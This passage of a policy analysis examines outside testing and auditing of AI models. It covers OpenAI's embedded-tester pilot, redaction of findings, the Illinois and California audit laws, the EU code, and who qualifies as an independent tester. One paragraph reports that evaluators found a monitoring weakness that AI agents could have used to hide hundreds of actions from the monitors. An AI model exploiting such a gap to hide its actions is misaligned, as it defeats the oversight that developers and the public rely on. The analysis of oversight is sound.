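The researchers consulted 49 people from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so the form probably collects the information developers need. But submitting it doesn't oblige a developer to reply or fix anything. Anonymous testers may also be identifiable, because a developer that receives the exact text of an attack could search its logs for the account that sent it.

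### When deeper access means less disclosure

A pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026 gave outside testers unusually deep access, with tight control over publication. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documentation and talk to some of the technical staff. Both researchers were escorted and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors.

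OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI had the right to redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. The evaluators said they expected more transparency next time. METR had also prepared private reports in its earlier study of four developers.

Redaction can cancel out most of the public benefit of giving testers better access. Suppose, in an invented example, that 20 out of 100 models have a serious flaw when they are tested. A tester with only the public product finds 8 of the flaws and publishes them all. The other 92 models get clean reports, but 12 of them, or 13%, are flawed. An embedded tester finds 18 of the 20 flaws, but the developer removes half of those from the public reports. That leaves 91 models with clean reports, of which 11, or 12%, have a flaw that was missed or removed. A bank relying on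 a clean report therefore faces almost the same risk of a flawed model with either kind of test.

The right to disclose redactions changes this a great deal. If the nine altered reports carry a notice, 82 clean reports remain without one, and only 2 of them cover a model with a flaw. But developers also remove genuine trade secrets. If they did so in 40 of the reports on sound models, 49 clean reports would carry a notice, and only 9 of those would conceal a flaw. A notice without an explanation would then help readers little, and they would need the kind of explanation that Apollo has the right to give.

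The deeper test can still protect people who never read about it. In the example, the developer learns of 18 flaws instead of 8, and customers are safer if it repairs them. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness from the summer pilot that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

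## Which rules define an independent tester, and who would meet them?

OpenAI negotiated the terms for its embedded assessors and could offer worse ones next year, whereas a law can set terms that a developer can't negotiate. In 2026 Illinois required annual audits of the largest developers, and California passed two laws on the independence of AI auditors. The European Union has had a voluntary code on outside evaluation since July 2025. These laws and the code define independence differently, so a tester can meet one definition and fail another.

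### Illinois: a compulsory audit

Illinois's governor signed the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Illinois was the first state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The Act applies this duty to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. The duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

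Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but not an amount that depends on the result. The developer must show the auditor all the materials reasonably needed for the audit, though it can forbid notes and copies and require the auditor to read everything on the developer's premises.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must usually describe what kind of material it removed and why. The Act entitles state officials only to a redacted copy, although Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's guide, suggests that the state receives the report itself.

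The audit checks whether the developer has complied with the Act, which is different from attacking its models. Each large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that includes its approach to outside testing. An auditor could confirm that the developer ran every test it promised without finding out whether those tests were any good.

The framework also covers only catastrophic risks, such as a single incident in which a model helps cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The bank's leaked statement and repeated $490 transfers would fall far below that. Vietnam's AI law comes closer to compulsory red-teaming. According to Cooley, it requires independent testing of high-risk systems before deployment and after significant changes.

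### California: two laws about auditors

California's governor signed both of the state's laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 lets the state designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The Government Operations Agency has until 2028 to write the criteria. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an applicant has any "operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses or that company's affiliates. The applicant may charge market rates, but not a fee that depends on the result.

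Designated organisations must report every year on their methods and any relevant changes in their funding. They don't have to publish their findings, and developers don't have to hire them.

Earlier, more ambitious versions of the bill would have had the state license private bodies to certify AI models, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If someone sued the developer of a certified model over an injury, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care. That would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification and a reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

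Legislators dropped the presumption and later a planned state commission on AI safety. In a letter of 25 August, BSA, a software industry group, welcomed the removal of the commission and of state-set safety standards. It argued that companies' own risk assessments can hold them accountable without the problems it sees in third-party audits. Under the final law, a court can treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

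The other law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit in California without registering. Covered audits examine the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a firm that only attacks a bank's AI agent to look for flaws probably won't have to register.

CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets out the most detailed rules on conflicts of interest:

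- An auditor can't have any financial, business, employment or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count.
- It can't evaluate its own work, including a system or assessment that it largely designed or ran for the client.
- It can't assign someone who worked on the subject of the audit as the client's employee in the previous 12 months.
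- Its staff can't look for a job with the client during the audit.

An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from working for the client for 12 months after the audit. The final version has no such ban, so an auditor can sign a favourable report and immediately apply for a job with the developer. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's independence rules instead.

The auditor gives its report to the client, and the law doesn't require either of them to publish it. But the report must describe any important gaps in the evidence or the auditor's access. If the bank asked a developer for such a report, it could see whether the auditor had examined the model or only documents about it.

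Neither law requires developers to be audited, but California may add that requirement later. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, describes the two laws as a first step towards future audit requirements.

### The European code

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers the general-purpose AI models that pose the most serious risks. An "independent external" evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, its subsidiaries or its associates, and must be free from the developer's control when reaching conclusions.

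Developers don't have to sign the code, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that the way regulators treat signatories gives developers a strong incentive to do so. A signatory must have qualified outside evaluators assess its model. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes two exceptions: the signatory can't find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts, or it has already shown that the model is about as safe as an existing one.

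The second exception could weaken the code considerably, because the developer itself compares the new model with the old one. For each serious risk, the new model must score no higher on simple tests of ability. The developer must also foresee no new way for the model to cause harm and know of no difference likely to increase the risk. GPT-6 Astra probably wouldn't qualify as similar to GPT-5.6 Sol on hacking, because it solved many more real-world problems in Irregular's tests. A retrained version of Sol with the same scores might qualify, even if the retraining had created a jailbreak that nobody had found.

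The code's rules on access are stronger. Evaluators should receive what they need, which could include the model's written reasoning, its internal signals and the version with the fewest safeguards. In return, they must follow strict confidentiality rules.

| | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Illinois SB 315 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | No management dependence on the developer | No interest likely to impair independence | No financial interest in either direction | No financial or management dependence |
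| Payment | Market rates, whatever the result | Reasonable pay allowed | Allowed, whatever the result | No financial dependence |
| Other business | The tester must manage conflicts | Barred if likely to impair independence | Barred if it counts as a financial interest | Barred if it creates dependence |
| Publication | Yearly report on methods and funding only | Report goes to the client | Developer publishes a redacted report | Confidentiality rules for evaluators |
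| Compulsory? | No | Registration is, from 2029, but audits are not | Yes, every year from 2028 | For signatories, with exceptions |

The proposed FRONTIER AI Act is missing from the table because it is a bill, so it doesn't bind anyone.

### What researchers and evaluators ask for

In their open letter of 18 September 2026, the researchers treated broad access, control over findings and protection from retaliation as minimum conditions. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that test AI systems, has a standard that sets minimum operating conditions on independence, access and transparency.

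The laws mostly cover who owns and pays the tester, while the letter mostly covers what the tester can see and publish. Testers need both kinds of independence, because lacking either can keep a flaw from the public.

Protection from retaliation is the hardest of the letter's conditions to write into a contract. AB 1405 forbids an audit firm from punishing employees who report the firm's misconduct, but it doesn't stop a developer from hiring a different firm the next year because the last report was harsh.

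### Who would qualify?

The table applies these rules to five kinds of tester, assuming that each has the necessary skills and tests the developer named in its description. "Depends" in the last column means the answer depends on the tester's agreement with the developer.

| Tester | SB 813 | AB 1405 | Illinois | EU code | Letter and Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm owned by the developer | No | No | No | No | No |
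| Contracted specialist firm | Yes | Yes, unless it would audit its own work | Yes | Only if it could do without the developer's fees | Depends |
| Consultancy with other business with the developer | Unclear | Probably not | Unclear | Probably | Depends |
| Nonprofit that takes no developer money | Probably | Yes | Probably | Probably | Depends |
| Government institute | Probably not | Unclear | Unclear | Probably | Depends |

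#### A rival's testing firm

Promptfoo can't qualify as an independent tester of OpenAI's models, but the rules are less clear on whether it qualifies for Anthropic's. OpenAI competes with Anthropic, so Promptfoo doesn't depend on Anthropic for money or management. Read literally, the core definitions in SB 813, the Illinois act and the European code would count it as independent. AB 1405 would probably exclude it, because its ban on conflicting interests is broad enough to include an owner's wish to make a competitor look bad.

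This gap matters more if a regulator starts assigning testers. Anthropic is unlikely to hire Promptfoo, but a regulator could assign Promptfoo to test Anthropic's systems. The regulator would need a rule against assigning a firm to its owner's competitors.

#### A specialist that needs the work

The European code bars financial dependence, which isn't the same as payment. A specialist firm with annual revenue of $20 million could survive a dispute with a developer that provides $1 million of it, but losing a developer that provides $10 million might put half the staff out of work. The definition doesn't include a percentage, so somebody will have to decide what share of revenue counts as dependence.

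Under AB 1405, a firm like Irregular could red-team a developer's model, but it couldn't then conduct a covered audit that examined the same tests, because it would be evaluating its own work. The rule is sensible, but the field is small, and the rule makes it hard for firms to switch between testing and auditing.

#### A consultancy with other business

Accenture could easily survive losing Anthropic's business, so it may meet a rule on financial independence that a small specialist fails, even though Accenture also helps companies install Anthropic's models and the specialist sells only testing.

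AB 1405 handles this better because its test is whether a business relationship would impair the auditor's judgement, however small a share of revenue it represents. The Illinois Act doesn't define "financial interest". If the term means only shares, Accenture's other work wouldn't matter, but if it includes profits from selling services built on the developer's models, Accenture wouldn't qualify.

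#### A nonprofit that needs access

METR takes no money from AI companies but relies on them for access to their models. SB 813 and the European code both bar operational dependence. If needing model access counted as operational dependence, no tester could qualify, because every tester needs a model to test. A more sensible criterion is whether the organisation could keep operating if the developer cut it off, and METR presumably could.

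In Illinois, a nonprofit would also have to follow generally accepted auditing standards. A group skilled at finding jailbreaks may have no experience auditing a company's management, and might need to work with accountants.

#### A government institute

SB 813 defines an AI auditor as a person, partnership, academic institution, nonprofit or corporation. A public body such as CAISI or UK AISI doesn't obviously fit any of those. The European definition covers any "natural or legal person", so it could include an institute that has legal personality or belongs to a body that does.

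A government tester doesn't need the developer's fees, but it may be influenced by its government's interests. The government might want a domestic company to win an export contract, or might buy the company's models for its army. The four definitions cover a tester's dependence on the developer but not on a minister.

### Remedies for choice and payment

All of these rules let the developer choose its tester. They make it harder to choose one with an obvious conflict of interest, but the developer can still choose the most lenient qualified firm.

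A regulator could assign testers instead of letting developers choose them. If ten firms qualified and two of them were lenient, a random draw would give the developer a lenient one only 20% of the time. The names could come from California's list of designated organisations. Illinois could then keep its audit and change only who selects the auditor.

Under pooled funding, each developer would contribute to a common fund, perhaps in proportion to its revenue, and the fund would pay the testers. A tester would then no longer risk losing a developer's fees by writing a harsh report. Contributions would have to be compulsory, because a developer could threaten to leave a voluntary pool after a bad report. The pool would also need to be combined with assigned testers, as it was in Gujarat.

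Requiring a developer to change its tester every few years is a weaker safeguard. It limits how close the two can become, and a new team may spot what the old one overlooked. But Gujarat already limited how long an auditor could work for one factory when researchers found that its pollution audits were unreliable. In AI, there may be so few testing firms that a tester expects to be rehired in a few years and still has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. Each departing tester would also take its knowledge of the developer's systems with it.

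### A right to publish

A right to publish would remove the developer's control over what the public learns, but not over access. The Illinois Act partly does this by requiring the developer to release the auditor's report even if it is unfavourable. But the developer redacts the report, and the Act gives the auditor no right to respond. An auditor who wasn't allowed to take notes would also struggle to show that a redaction was unjustified.

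The restriction on notes could clash with California's rules. AB 1405 requires registered auditors to keep the evidence behind their results for at least ten years, while Illinois lets developers forbid auditors to keep copies. A firm that wanted to use the same work in both states would need the developer to let it keep copies.

A better rule would let the tester publish after the developer has had a fixed period to fix problems, such as 60 days. If the developer claimed that a passage would expose a trade secret or help attackers, someone outside both organisations could read it and decide whether to redact it. The tester should at least be able to explain how a redaction affects its conclusions, as Apollo can under its agreement with OpenAI.

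### Remedies for a firm that a developer has bought

OpenAI could separate Promptfoo from the people who build and launch its models. Promptfoo's managers would need a budget fixed for several years, the power to choose what to test and the right to publish without approval. OpenAI would also have to agree not to fire them for their findings. This would protect the staff from day-to-day pressure, but OpenAI would still own Promptfoo and could undo the arrangement at any time.

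Internal separation probably wouldn't make Promptfoo an independent tester of OpenAI's models under any of the four definitions. SB 813 and the European code would still treat ownership as a source of dependence, and OpenAI would still have a financial interest under the Illinois act. The separation would mainly benefit customers who use the tool anyway and want some assurance that the sales team doesn't set the severity ratings.

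OpenAI could go further and transfer the open-source project to a foundation governed by several developers, users and researchers. OpenAI would then lose the power to change the licence, reject improvements or neglect connections to rivals' models. Anthropic and Google could contribute attacks without giving them to a project that a competitor controls.

The foundation would also need the attacks that run only on Promptfoo's servers, and engineers who know the software. If OpenAI kept both, the foundation would govern a weaker tool and depend on OpenAI for most of its improvements. Ten engineers at $300,000 each would cost $3 million a year, which several large companies could easily share. OpenAI would have less reason to agree, because it would be giving away part of what it bought.

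### The costs of independence

The most immediate drawback is a shortage of testers. Before the EU finished its code, the European think tank interface noted that outside evaluation was still a new field. The think tank proposed requiring third-party assessment by default, exempting developers only if they couldn't find a qualified assessor in a four-week search. That would give new firms a reason to enter the market, since they would know that developers had to look for them. The think tank also wanted the EU's AI Office to accredit evaluators, so developers would trust them with sensitive information.

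Accreditation fees could also exclude some independent testers. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year to run an earlier version of the auditor scheme. If 25 firms registered and their fees had to cover the full cost, each would pay $200,000 to $400,000 a year. A large consultancy could afford that, but university groups and small nonprofits, which have the fewest commercial ties, might not be able to. The state could avoid the problem by charging according to income or paying part of the cost.

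Every additional tester with deep access also increases the risk of leaks. If each team had a 1% chance of leaking something important in a year, five teams would bring the risk to about 5%. Banning notes and copies reduces this risk but also makes the evidence worse. It would probably be better to let testers keep notes on the developer's own secure machines and have a third party preserve them in case of a dispute.

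Delay depends on when the check takes place. The Illinois audit is annual, so it needn't hold up a launch, but a developer that released a new model every two months could release six between audits. A test before each release would be more useful but more disruptive, especially if the regulator took three weeks to assign a tester. The regulator could shorten the wait by agreeing on contracts and confidentiality terms with a list of firms in advance.

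Developers may also respond to compulsory audits by trying to keep the findings narrow. The law firm Cooley warns its clients that an audit report can become a roadmap for regulators and evidence in a lawsuit, and advises them to review how legal privilege applies. That's ordinary legal advice, but a company that takes it too far could end up with a report that identifies very few problems to fix.

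Finally, the industry could capture the body that designates or assigns the testers. California's agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from AI companies. It needs the engineers' knowledge, and SB 813 calls for engineers from competing companies, which makes it harder for one developer to dominate. But the companies might all agree on criteria that exclude the strictest testers. If four strict firms were excluded from the list of ten in the earlier example, the chance of drawing a lenient one would rise from 20% to 33%, even though the draw would still be random. Publishing the reasons for each rejection or letting a second public body hear appeals would make such exclusions easier to notice.
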